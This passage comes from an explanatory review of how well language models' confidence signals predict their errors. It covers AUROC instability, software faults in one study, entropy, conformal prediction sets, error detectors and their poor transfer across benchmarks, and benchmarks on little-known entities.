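A model's overall score is much more stable. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) compared AUROC values for 20 of the models on the Atlas questions and on a separate sample of 500 MMLU questions, of which only 71 were also in the Atlas, and found a correlation of 0.88. This is better evidence than agreement between two halves of a single test. Rahnev found that people's scores agreed closely between halves (above 0.83 with at least 100 trials), but that most measures agreed poorly when the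 same people took the test again. The Atlas can therefore show which models have informative confidence on MMLU questions, but it can't reliably show where each model's confidence fails.

If the subjects within a domain such as Natural Science belonged together, models whose confidence works well in chemistry would tend to have confidence that works well in physics too. Cacioli compared the pattern of AUROC values for pairs of subjects and found an average similarity of 0.173 both within domains and between them. The test is rough, since 1,500 questions spread over 57 subjects leaves about 26 per subject, but its results don't favor these six domains over any other way of grouping the subjects. Cacioli describes the domains as a pragmatic grouping.

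### How few errors make AUROC unstable

The profiles are noisy mainly because strong models make few mistakes on MMLU. With $k$ wrong answers, the formula for Type-2 AUROC can be rewritten as

$$\text{Type-2 AUROC}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}u_j$$

where $u_j$ is the share of right answers that got higher confidence than wrong answer $j$, counting ties as half. Each wrong answer therefore contributes $1/k$ of the result, however many right answers there are.

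Suppose a model answers 250 questions and gets eight wrong. It gives 95% confidence to all its right answers and to five of the wrong ones, and 80% to the other three. The five errors at 95% tie with every right answer and count 0.5 each, while the three at 80% count 1 each, so the AUROC is (5 × 0.5 + 3 × 1)/8 ≈ 0.69. If one more error had received 80% confidence, the AUROC would be 0.75, and with one fewer, it would be 0.63. Changing the confidence on two errors can therefore shift the AUROC by more than the gap between the Atlas's best and worst domains. With 80 errors instead of eight, each would shift it by less than 0.01.

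Of the 198 combinations of model and domain, 28 include fewer than ten errors, and almost half include fewer than 20. Humanities and Formal Reasoning account for 22 of the 28. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made eight errors in Humanities, and its AUROC there is 0.70 with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.94, so its true AUROC could be anything from worse than guessing to nearly perfect.

The weakest models have the most precise results. Gemma 3 1B made more than 100 errors in every domain, and all its intervals are less than 0.06 wide. They are centered on 0.5 because the model stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions. To measure good models as precisely, Cacioli would need far more questions or much harder ones.

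### Gemini 2.5 Pro, a partial exception

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the widest gap between subjects of any model in the Atlas, scoring 0.889 in Applied/Professional and 0.485 in Natural Science. The 95% intervals are far apart, at 0.794–0.960 and 0.469–0.497. In the first version, Cacioli took this as confirmation that the difference was real.

But the model made only seven errors in its 171 science questions, and seven errors should not give an interval that narrow. Ties would explain it. Suppose the model gave the same top confidence to all seven wrong answers and to 159 of the 164 right ones, and a lower confidence to the other five. The right answers would then tie with the wrong ones or lose to them, and the AUROC would be

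$$\frac{0.5\times 159}{164}\approx 0.485$$

which matches the published figure. The interval comes from randomly redrawing the model's own answers. If none of its seven errors had a low confidence, none of the errors in any redraw would have one either, so the interval would be narrow however small the sample.

If the model had given just one of the seven errors a lower confidence than every right answer, the AUROC would have been about 0.56. Seven errors are also too few to show that the model never gives its scientific errors such low confidence. A model that did so for 35% of them would still do so for none of seven about one time in 20, since 0.65⁷ is about 0.05. Its long-run AUROC could be about 0.66, which is average for Natural Science in the Atlas.

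Even 0.66 is well below the interval for Applied/Professional, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was probably more informative on professional questions than on scientific ones. But the size of the gap is likely to be partly due to chance, because this profile was picked out as the most extreme of 33 noisy ones.

### Better doubt or fewer confident errors

A new version of a model may have a higher AUROC because it has stopped making some mistakes, rather than because it has become better at recognizing the mistakes it makes.

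Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers, two with low confidence and eight with the same high confidence as all its right answers. Its AUROC is (8 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/10 = 0.60. If a new version made the same ten errors but gave five of them low confidence, the AUROC would rise to (5 × 0.5 + 5 × 1)/10 = 0.75. If the new version instead corrected six of the eight high-confidence errors and changed nothing else, four errors would remain, two of them with low confidence, and the AUROC would also be (2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/4 = 0.75.

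In the Atlas, overall AUROC rose from about 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.81 for Opus 4.5, while the number of errors on 1,500 questions fell only from 86 to 79. Cacioli compared the generations question by question and found a real improvement in how well the newer model's confidence tracked its errors. The same was true of Opus 4.7, which made 80 errors, although its overall AUROC was no higher than Opus 4.5's.

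Google's Gemma models made a larger jump, from about 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B. Cacioli originally presented this jump as the clearest evidence that training can greatly improve a model's monitoring of itself. But errors also fell from 321 to 91, and according to the question-by-question comparison, the gain came from the removal of those errors.

On questions like MMLU's, either kind of improvement makes high confidence a better sign that an answer is correct. Which kind it is matters more on harder material. If Gemma 4 31B makes as many mistakes there as its predecessor made on MMLU, the Atlas gives no reason to expect it to doubt more of them than its predecessor did.

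### Do related models have similar profiles?

Models from one developer usually share training data and methods, so they might also share weak domains. Cacioli found that profiles were more similar within families than between them, and that the difference was statistically significant for all families combined. In the first version, the difference was also significant for Anthropic, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen individually. After a correction for testing several families, it was significant only for Anthropic.

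Unreliable profiles make any such similarity hard to detect. If each profile has a reliability of 0.28, two models with exactly the same underlying strengths would correlate at only about 0.28 on average. The other families' failure to pass is therefore not good evidence that their models differ.

The positive result for Anthropic also calls for caution. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all have their lowest AUROC in Humanities, but each of these scores is based on seven or eight errors. If the three models failed on largely the same questions, their agreement may reflect a few odd questions rather than a shared weakness in the humanities.

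### A default value mistaken for a model's confidence

In the first version of the Atlas, GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, varied its stated confidence more than any other model. But its overall AUROC was only 0.530, and in Natural Science it was 0.436, worse than guessing. Cacioli described it as a model that expressed plenty of uncertainty in the wrong places. GPT-oss-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, scored 0.793.

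Most of that uncertainty came from Cacioli's software, which recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it failed to find a number in a response. This happened on 980 of the 1,500 questions. The log contains no case in which the model itself stated 50.

A short calculation shows how this could make good confidence look useless. About 65% of the values were defaults, and they had almost nothing to do with correctness: the model's accuracy was 90.0% on those questions and 89.2% on the rest. Suppose that the genuine values were all above 50 and had an AUROC of $A$. Only the remaining 35% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones carry any information, so the result for the mixed data is

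$$0.5+0.35^2\,(A-0.5)$$

If $A$ is 0.75, this gives 0.53, the figure Cacioli first published.

With the defaults removed, the model's AUROC is 0.829 in Applied/Professional, 0.855 in Factual and 0.760 in Natural Science. The remaining questions are not a random sample, and the score for Formal Reasoning (0.515) is based on only two wrong answers. Even with these limits, the results no longer support the earlier finding that the smaller model was far better at judging its own answers.

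A similar fault affected another of Cacioli's tests, in which models could keep or withdraw their answers. DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 of 72 free-text questions. The software recorded each refusal as an answer that the model had kept and bet on, and the scoring counted it as an error. As a result, the model falsely appeared to keep its wrong answers and withdraw its right ones. Cacioli now recommends removing refusals and default values before computing anything, and reporting how many there were.

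### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

The keep-or-withdraw test is one way to check whether the Atlas results depend on asking models to rate their confidence with a number. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) describes 524 questions in six tasks, including attention, judgments of magnitude and reasoning about invented words. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, then whether to bet that it was correct. A model with well-placed doubts should withdraw wrong answers more often than right ones.

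Cacioli later reanalyzed the results for 20 models, excluding the free-text task because its grading was unreliable. The remaining 452 questions each had two possible answers. Fifteen of the models were measurably more likely to withdraw wrong answers than correct ones. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, which makes its choices useless for filtering out errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept 26 of 27.

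All three of these models did well on MMLU when asked to state their confidence as a number, with AUROC values in the Atlas of 0.769 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.765 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.745 for the Qwen model. Three Gemma 3 models showed the opposite pattern. Their withdrawals tracked errors, but their stated confidence on MMLU was at best slightly better than guessing. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between the two tests was −0.07, so a model's result on one test did not help predict its result on the other.

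The format may not be the only cause of the different results. The two tests also used different questions, and ten of the models made fewer than 35 errors in the keep-or-withdraw test, so its scores are noisy as well. Isolating the effect of the format would require giving the same models the same questions in both forms.

The usefulness of a numerical confidence score depends on the threshold for rejecting answers. The median model in the Atlas gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions, so a rule that rejects answers below 50 would reject almost nothing. For 24 of the 33 models, it would keep nearly all the errors. A threshold between 90 and 95 separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in 28 or 29 of the models, though only slightly in some.

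## Uncertainty read from the probabilities of answers

Most models in the Atlas gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90 or more, so these ratings are of little use for separating good answers from bad ones. The probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers are finer-grained, and researchers can read them without asking the model to rate itself. But companies often withhold these probabilities, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, many of them small or old.

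The probabilities a model assigns to its answers usually help predict its errors. How much they help depends on the subject, though the studies disagree on where they help least.

### Answer entropy

Suppose a question has $K$ options and the model gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$. The answer entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The entropy $H$ of the answer probabilities is zero when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$, when all $K$ options are equally likely. The quantity $2^H$ is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally likely options that would produce the same entropy.

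| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.36 | 2.6 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.0 |

Entropy differs from the chance of a mistake. The third row has a higher entropy than the second, although its best answer has a probability of 70% rather than 50%. Entropy also does not depend on which option is correct, so a model that puts 97% on a wrong answer has the same low entropy as one that puts 97% on the right answer.

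### Entropy in 14 subjects

Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, tested how well entropy predicts errors on MMLU-Pro. This harder version of MMLU has about 12,000 questions in 14 subject categories, usually with ten options per question. The models replied with only an option number, and the researchers computed the entropy of that reply over the model's whole vocabulary. They measured success with an equivalent of the Type-2 AUROC, using low entropy in place of high confidence.

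| Subject | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Psychology | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Physics | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Engineering | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| History | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| All questions | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

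Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts errors in subjects that depend on knowledge, such as biology (0.73), but not in those that depend on reasoning, such as mathematics (0.55). Both figures come from one model, Microsoft's Phi-4. For Qwen 72B, the figure for mathematics was 0.73, the same as Phi-4's for biology.

The division between knowledge and reasoning is also less clear than these two subjects suggest. Law and history depend heavily on knowledge, yet they were the two subjects where entropy worked worst for Qwen 72B, and law was the worst for Phi-4 and Qwen 1.5B. The researchers had another language model label whether each question needed complex reasoning. Entropy worked better on the questions that did not, but only by 0.03 to 0.07, compared with a gap of 0.16 to 0.23 between a model's best and worst subjects. The labels may be poor, since the labeling model's difficulty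 ratings predicted errors no better than guessing (0.49).

Biology ranked first or tied for first for all four models, so its position is fairly secure. If a model got a fifth of the 717 biology questions wrong, the standard error of its score would be about 0.03. Phi-4's gap between biology and mathematics is therefore much too large to be chance, but the order of its middle subjects is not reliable because most of them score between 0.58 and 0.65.

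Law's low scores are hard to reconcile with the Atlas, where law belonged to the domain with the most informative confidence. The two studies used different models, questions and signals, any of which could explain the conflict. Some MMLU-Pro questions may also be unsuitable. For example, one asks which criticism of a legal scholar's distinction is most compelling. If the reference answer is a matter of opinion, no confidence signal can predict very well whether a model will match it.

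The largest model had the best discrimination, but Qwen 1.5B was the best calibrated of the four when Sychev and colleagues converted entropy into a confidence level. All four were overconfident when their entropy was low.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so the entropy of a single answer token is only part of the available signal. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) averaged the entropy over everything that three open-weight reasoning models wrote in response to 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and a set of olympiad mathematics problems. This average predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.673.

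Response length did slightly better, at 0.686, because models tend to write more when they get a question wrong. The median wrong response was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. When Braun and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, length became almost useless (0.524) but entropy still scored 0.658, so entropy contains information about errors that length does not. Sampling ten answers and measuring how much their meanings varied scored 0.678 before the adjustment for length, hardly better than entropy from a single response.

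### Prediction sets

*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers. Unlike entropy, which is a single number, the set shows which answers a user should still consider. The user chooses how often the set must contain the right answer, for example 90% of the time. The paper's benchmark, LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, measures uncertainty by the average size of these sets.

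The simpler of the two versions they used has three steps:

1. Run the model on $n$ calibration questions with known answers. For each, compute the score $s=1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right option. A score near 1 means that the model had almost ruled out the right answer.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$ and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
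3. For a new question, keep every option whose probability is at least $1-\hat q$.

Suppose there are 19 calibration questions and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The threshold is the 18th lowest score, because (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 18. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives options A to F probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, the set contains A and B. If it gives A a probability of 0.90, the set contains only A. With probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.16, 0.05 and 0.04, the set contains four options. A larger set means more uncertainty because the model's probabilities rule out fewer answers.

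The 90% guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new question comes from the same source as the 19 calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The set misses the right answer only when that score ranks in the top two, which happens 2 times in 20.

Set size, unlike entropy, also reflects how often the model has been badly wrong. Suppose a second model gives the same six probabilities, from 0.55 to 0.01, but has a threshold of 0.96 because it often gave the right answer very little probability on the calibration questions. Its set must include every option with a probability of at least 0.04, so it contains four options instead of two.

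Ye and colleagues converted InternLM-7B's entropy on MMLU questions into an equivalent number of options, as in the table above. The average was 2.9, but sets of that size contained the right answer only 83% of the time. The conformal sets averaged 3.5 options and contained it 91% of the time.

The guarantee applies to the whole mix of questions, not to each subject. With equal numbers of biology and law questions, the sets could reach 90% overall by containing the right answer 98% of the time in biology and 82% in law. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler version can fall short of the target on hard questions and exceed it on easy ones. A guarantee for law therefore requires calibrating on law questions alone.

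### What the set sizes showed

LLM-Uncertainty-Bench has 10,000 questions for each of five tasks, including general knowledge (from MMLU), reading comprehension and choosing a reply in a dialogue. Each question has six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". The main results compare tasks rather than subjects. The models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, so the benchmark's method is now more useful than its results.

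Ye and colleagues emphasize that a more accurate model can be less certain. On the MMLU questions, Qwen-7B answered 55% correctly and its sets averaged 3.26 options, while Llama-2-7B answered 46% correctly and its sets averaged 3.20. Such cases are exceptions. When results are averaged over the five tasks, ranking the 11 models by set size instead of accuracy changes only the order of those in seventh to ninth place.

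Set size is more useful for comparing a single model's answers. InternLM-7B answered 87% of MMLU questions correctly when its set contained one option, 52% when it contained three, and 13% when it contained all six.

The method also works, with some limitations, for models whose probabilities are not available. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4 each question 50 times and used the frequency of each option as its probability. GPT-4's sets averaged 1.65 options, the smallest in that comparison. With free-text answers the guarantee no longer holds, because the right answer may not be among the samples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, sets built from 20 sampled answers contained the right one only 77% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

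### UBench: confidence in a proposed answer

*UBENCH* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows the model a question with a proposed answer, which may be right or wrong, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. The model chooses one of ten ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and the researchers use the midpoint as its confidence. They therefore do not need the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. The 11,978 questions come from 24 existing datasets covering knowledge, language, understanding and reasoning.

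UBench measures how well a model judges answers it is given, which may differ from how well it judges its own. For example, a model could recognize a wrong date in a given answer and still confidently produce wrong dates itself.

UBench scores also measure calibration rather than discrimination, so a good score is weak evidence that a model's confidence would help a user find errors.

Wang and colleagues report that their method, UBench, is usually better calibrated than the alternatives, including the answer probabilities used by Ye and colleagues. On one dataset, UBench's calibration error for Llama 3 8B was 7.5%, compared with 31.8% for the probabilities. But for GPT-3.5 on the same dataset, a method based on repeated prompting had a lower error than UBench (19.1% compared with 25.7%). Each comparison used three samples of 100 questions.

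### Trivia questions by subject

Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* also compared subjects. The four small open-weight models answered 5,000 TriviaQA questions in their own words, and the paper again used the average log-probability of each answer as the measure of confidence.

Cacioli had first used a ratio from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that Type-2 AUROC comes from. That ratio assumes a choice between two alternatives, which free-text questions do not offer, so the current version replaces it with a measure from information theory:

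$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before one looks at the model's confidence. The numerator is the amount of that uncertainty the confidence removes. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and 80% of the high-confidence answers are right but only 20% of the low-confidence ones. Half of all its answers are then right, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the confidence lowers it to 0.72 bits, a reduction of 0.28 bits, so the measure is 0.28. The AUROC would be 0.80.

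| Domain | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Gemma 2 9B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture and entertainment | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

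Science and technology was the weakest domain for all four models, but often by a tiny margin. Gemma's score was 0.079 there and 0.084 in geography. The published 95% intervals for the full set of questions are about ±0.02. Science and technology has only 634 questions, so its intervals should be nearly three times as wide, at roughly ±0.05. By that estimate, only Llama 3 8B Instruct is clearly worse in science and technology than in its next-weakest domain. The evidence that confidence is less informative than average on science questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is least informative there.

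### How better grading changed the results

These figures differ considerably from those in Cacioli's earlier versions because the earlier grading software accepted only answers that matched a listed reference answer exactly or very closely. It often marked an answer wrong if the model put the right name in a full sentence. Of the answers that human graders judged correct, the software rejected 53% for one model and 26% for another.

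Cacioli changed the software to accept any answer that contains a listed name. Its agreement with human graders rose from 76% to 86%, and the measured accuracy of Mistral, the most affected model, rose from 43% to 56%. Mistral's confidence had seemed the most informative of the four models, with a score of 0.328, but its corrected score of 0.206 put it third. An apparent rule that less accurate models have more informative confidence also failed. The rank correlation between accuracy and the informativeness of confidence weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA, and it was zero on a second question set.

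The fault may have inflated Mistral's score because long answers tend to have a different average token probability from short ones. The confidence measure could then partly predict whether the software would recognize an answer, rather than whether the answer was correct.

The ranking of domains changed for two reasons. First, correcting the grades moved Gemma's weakest domain from geography to science and technology, which is now the weakest for all four models. Second, the earlier version reported only four domains, of which arts and literature was the strongest for every model. After Cacioli added pop culture and sports, pop culture became the strongest for three models and sports for the fourth.

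Human graders judged that 18% of the answers the corrected software rejects are right, and this rate varies by a factor of 2.4 between models. If it also varies between subjects, grading errors could explain some of the remaining differences. Only 0.005 separates Gemma's weakest domain from the next weakest, so a small correction could again change which domain is weakest.

Natural science was also one of the weaker domains in the Atlas, which tested mostly different models and used the confidence they stated on multiple-choice questions. This is not fully independent confirmation, because Cacioli wrote both studies, designed both analyses and chose both sets of domains. Both analyses also needed substantial corrections after a software fault.

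Sychev and colleagues, a separate group, found that entropy worked best in biology, while physics and chemistry were among its worst subjects for Mistral Small. A single "science" score may therefore average over subjects in which a model's confidence behaves very differently.

### Detectors fitted to one benchmark

Entropy and average log-probability need no training. Many researchers instead train a detector, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is wrong. They train it on answers already marked right or wrong. Detectors often do better than entropy on the benchmark that supplied those answers, but several studies from 2026 found that they do much worse on other benchmarks.

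Braun and colleagues fitted five kinds of detector to 256 answers from one benchmark, used another 256 to adjust the settings, and then tested the detectors on three other benchmarks. Linear classifiers and small neural networks had average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.82 on the benchmark they were fitted to, but only 0.60 to 0.69 on the others. One network fitted to TriviaQA scored exactly 0.50 on each of the other three, the same as a detector that gives every answer the same score.

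A much simpler detector lost only 0.01 to 0.04. It takes the difference between the average internal state for wrong answers and the average for right ones, and measures how far a new answer's internal state lies in that direction. It was usually less accurate on its own benchmark, but it had fewer adjustable parts and so less opportunity to learn that benchmark's peculiarities. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off across seven datasets. Detectors that used raw internal states did best on familiar data, while those that used compressed summaries of the states did better on unfamiliar data. Performance fell most when the type of task changed, for example from short answers to multiple choice.

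The format of the questions may matter more than their subject. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports results for BioMistral-7B, a medical model, on four sets of medical questions. Two are MedMCQA and MedQA, which contain multiple-choice exam questions. The other two are the automatically generated and human-labeled parts of PubMedQA, which contain questions about research abstracts.

| Fitted to | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, automatic | PubMedQA, labeled |
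|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| MedQA | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| PubMedQA, automatic | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| PubMedQA, labeled | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Detectors fitted to either part of PubMedQA worked reasonably well on the other part but performed close to chance on the exam questions. All four sets are about medicine, so a change of subject cannot explain the failure.

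*ActMap* (2026) reports the same pattern outside medicine. A detector fitted to TriviaQA scored 0.837 on another set of short factual questions. A detector fitted to both sets scored 0.617 on school mathematics problems and 0.512 on news summaries.

Some detectors transfer better, such as the one in *TriLens* (2026), which uses the entropy of the predictions implied by each layer of the model. It averaged 0.848 on benchmarks it was not fitted to, compared with 0.907 on those it was, and never fell below 0.79. Two older detectors averaged 0.738 and 0.678 in the same transfer test. The test covered only four benchmarks, but it suggests that poor transfer can be avoided.

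These failures could mislead a researcher who is trying to locate a model's weak subjects. Suppose a detector fitted to trivia questions predicts errors badly in mathematics. The model's internal activity may lack a good signal of its mathematical errors, or it may contain one that this detector misses. To find out which, the researcher would need to fit a second detector to mathematics questions and see whether it did better.

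Detectors transfer even less well between models. In *ActMap*, detectors fitted to two models averaged 0.510 on a third, and transfer between the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 was also near chance. *CHORD* (2026) reports similar failures for three other kinds of detector. Two models can lack the same facts but represent their uncertainty about them differently, so these results do not mean that the models have different weak subjects.

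## Tests built on rare and invented entities

The tests described so far group their questions by subject, but whether a model knows a fact may depend more on how widely the fact is repeated than on its subject. Some benchmarks therefore compare models' answers about well-known and little-known entities (people, places and other named things). Others ask about entities that do not exist, to see whether a model makes up facts about them.

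### Why models learn rare facts badly

During pretraining, each appearance of a fact slightly changes the model's parameters. A fact's expected influence is therefore proportional to how often it appears, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026). Later updates from more common text can overwrite a rare fact's small contribution. A model that lacks a fact can still reduce its prediction error by producing something typical, such as describing a particular person from eighteenth-century France as a peasant.

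The survey gives examples of this problem within single subjects. Models do well on bar exam questions but often invent answers about local statutes and lower-court procedures. They do well on common illnesses, but in one study open-weight models missed about 60% of rare diseases, even when the prompt included the relevant clinical features. A low score in law or medicine may therefore mean only that the questions were about obscure law or rare diseases.

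### ComparisonQA: one question, two entities

Two earlier tests, PopQA (2023) and Head-to-Tail (2024), found that models answer less accurately about less popular entities. But the questions in both tests varied from entity to entity, so those about obscure entities may simply have been harder. *ComparisonQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem by asking the same question about a well-known entity and a little-known one.

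The entities came from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and the number of relationships it records for an entity served as the measure of fame. Entities with more than 185 relationships counted as well known, and those with fewer than 107 as little known. Of 1,000 randomly chosen entities, 119 were well known and 621 were little known.

Zong and colleagues paired entities from the same category, such as two racers. GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of both and wrote a question that applied to both but had a different answer for each. One question is what type of racing a racer mainly takes part in. The answer is road cycling for Alexis Vuillermoz (238 relationships) and motorcycle racing for Jamie Stauffer (66 relationships). GPT-4o-mini added two false options, mountain biking and go-kart racing. The benchmark has 283,455 such pairs.

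All 16 models tested were less accurate on the little-known entities, usually by 6 to 15 percentage points. These were 2024 models, and current ones would probably score higher on both groups.

Using the same question removes only one difference between the groups. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that they controlled how well known the entity is, but not how often the particular fact appears in text. Well-known entities may also be more likely to have typical answers, which would help a model that guesses.

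GPT-4o's error rate rose from 6% for well-known entities to 14% for little-known ones, and its average stated uncertainty rose from 14% to 31%. GPT-4o-mini's error rate rose from 14% to 26%, but its uncertainty rose only from 14% to 18%. Stated uncertainty also depends on the prompt. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o's average uncertainty was 28% for well-known entities and 46% for little-known ones, although its accuracy hardly changed.

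### Checking for lucky guesses

A model can choose the right option without knowing the answer. Zong and colleagues use a two-round method to catch such guesses. In the first round, the model answers the multiple-choice question, and the researchers classify its uncertainty as high or low relative to its own average. For open-weight models, they measure uncertainty by how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer written as a statement. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they use the uncertainty the model states.

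| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | Counts as known | Goes to second round |
| High uncertainty | Goes to second round | Counts as unknown |

In the second round, the model sees each of the four options as a separate statement and judges whether it is true or false. It gets credit only if all four judgments are right. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16, compared with one in four on the original question.

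| Model | Well-known, first round | Little-known, first round | Well-known, final | Little-known, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 87% | 80% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 73% | 71% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80% | 69% | 72% | 55% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 67% | 67% | 54% |

The gap between well-known and little-known entities grew for every model, and for GPT-4o it grew from 7 points to 24. Zong and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge of little-known entities is much less robust.

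The method itself produces part of this increase, because a model is uncertain more often about little-known entities and so faces the harder second round more often. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions about each group correctly in the first round, and 60% of the right answers that go to the second round remain right. Ignore any wrong answers that the second round might correct. If 20% of the model's right answers about well-known entities go to the second round, its final score for them is 80 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73.6%. If 60% of its right answers about little-known entities do, its final score for them is 80 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 60.8%. The final scores differ by about 13 points, even though the model was equally accurate on both groups in each round.

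The final scores therefore combine error with uncertainty. They are also a poor basis for comparing the GPT models with the open-weight ones, because uncertainty was measured differently for the two groups.

### Using doubt to find sound questions

Zong and colleagues also used uncertainty to remove faulty questions. Some had a wrong answer marked as correct or had more than one right answer. Others gave the answer away in their wording, such as a question about where a Sydney tram operated that has "Sydney, Australia" as an option.

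Zong and colleagues expected models to answer many of the questions about little-known entities correctly and with low uncertainty. The answer options can reveal which one is correct, and if GPT-4o-mini wrote a question from memory instead of from the DBpedia description, other models may have learned the same information. The researchers therefore ran six open-weight models on these questions, discarded the 20% with the lowest total uncertainty, and kept only questions that at least three of the models had answered wrongly. This left 81,136 questions, of which GPT-4o answered 70% correctly.

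Filtering by uncertainty removed more faulty questions than filtering by wrong answers when both kept the same number of questions. One likely reason is that filtering by wrong answers tends to keep questions with faulty reference answers, as in AA-Omniscience. Filtering by uncertainty can remove those questions if the models that fail them are confident.

The evidence for the filter is limited, however. Three postgraduate students had checked 200 question pairs and found that 4.5% were unsound and that 9.4% of the sound ones gave away the answer. After filtering, the reported rates were 1.5% and 2.1%. But the filter keeps only 29% of questions, so about 57 of the 200 pairs would remain, and each of the lower rates represents about one question.

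### Beyond Questions: everything a model can say about an entity

A fixed set of questions can reveal only the gaps that its writers thought to test. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead ask a model for all the facts it has about an entity. The model returns a list of short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a building, "architect" and a name. They instruct the model to return an empty list if the entity is unknown to it.

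The benchmark has 10,000 entities, chosen at random from Wikipedia articles that are reasonably long and informative. For each, Giordano and Razniewski collected reference facts from the article and up to 20 web documents. Another language model, Gemma 4 26B, compares these sources with the model's list to obtain two measures:

- *Precision* ($P$) is the share of the model's statements that the sources support.
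- *Recall* ($R$) is the share of the reference facts that the model's list covers.

The main score, F1, is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision of the 20 models tested, at 83%, but a recall of only 9%, so its F1 was 0.16. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, 0.378, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 26%.

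A model can have low precision without saying many false things. Across all models, the sources contradicted only 7% of the statements and neither supported nor contradicted 44%. Some of that 44% may be true, since 20 documents contain on average only 41% of the information found in 200. The judging model also agrees with human judgments only 83% of the time.

### Scores by domain

Giordano and Razniewski also chose 100 entities from each of ten domains and tested three models on them.

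| Domain | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 0.469 | 0.380 | 0.165 |
| Scientific concept | 0.403 | 0.377 | 0.107 |
| Organization | 0.390 | 0.271 | 0.087 |
| Work of art | 0.386 | 0.255 | 0.093 |
| Cultural concept | 0.353 | 0.275 | 0.052 |
| Animal | 0.340 | 0.367 | 0.065 |
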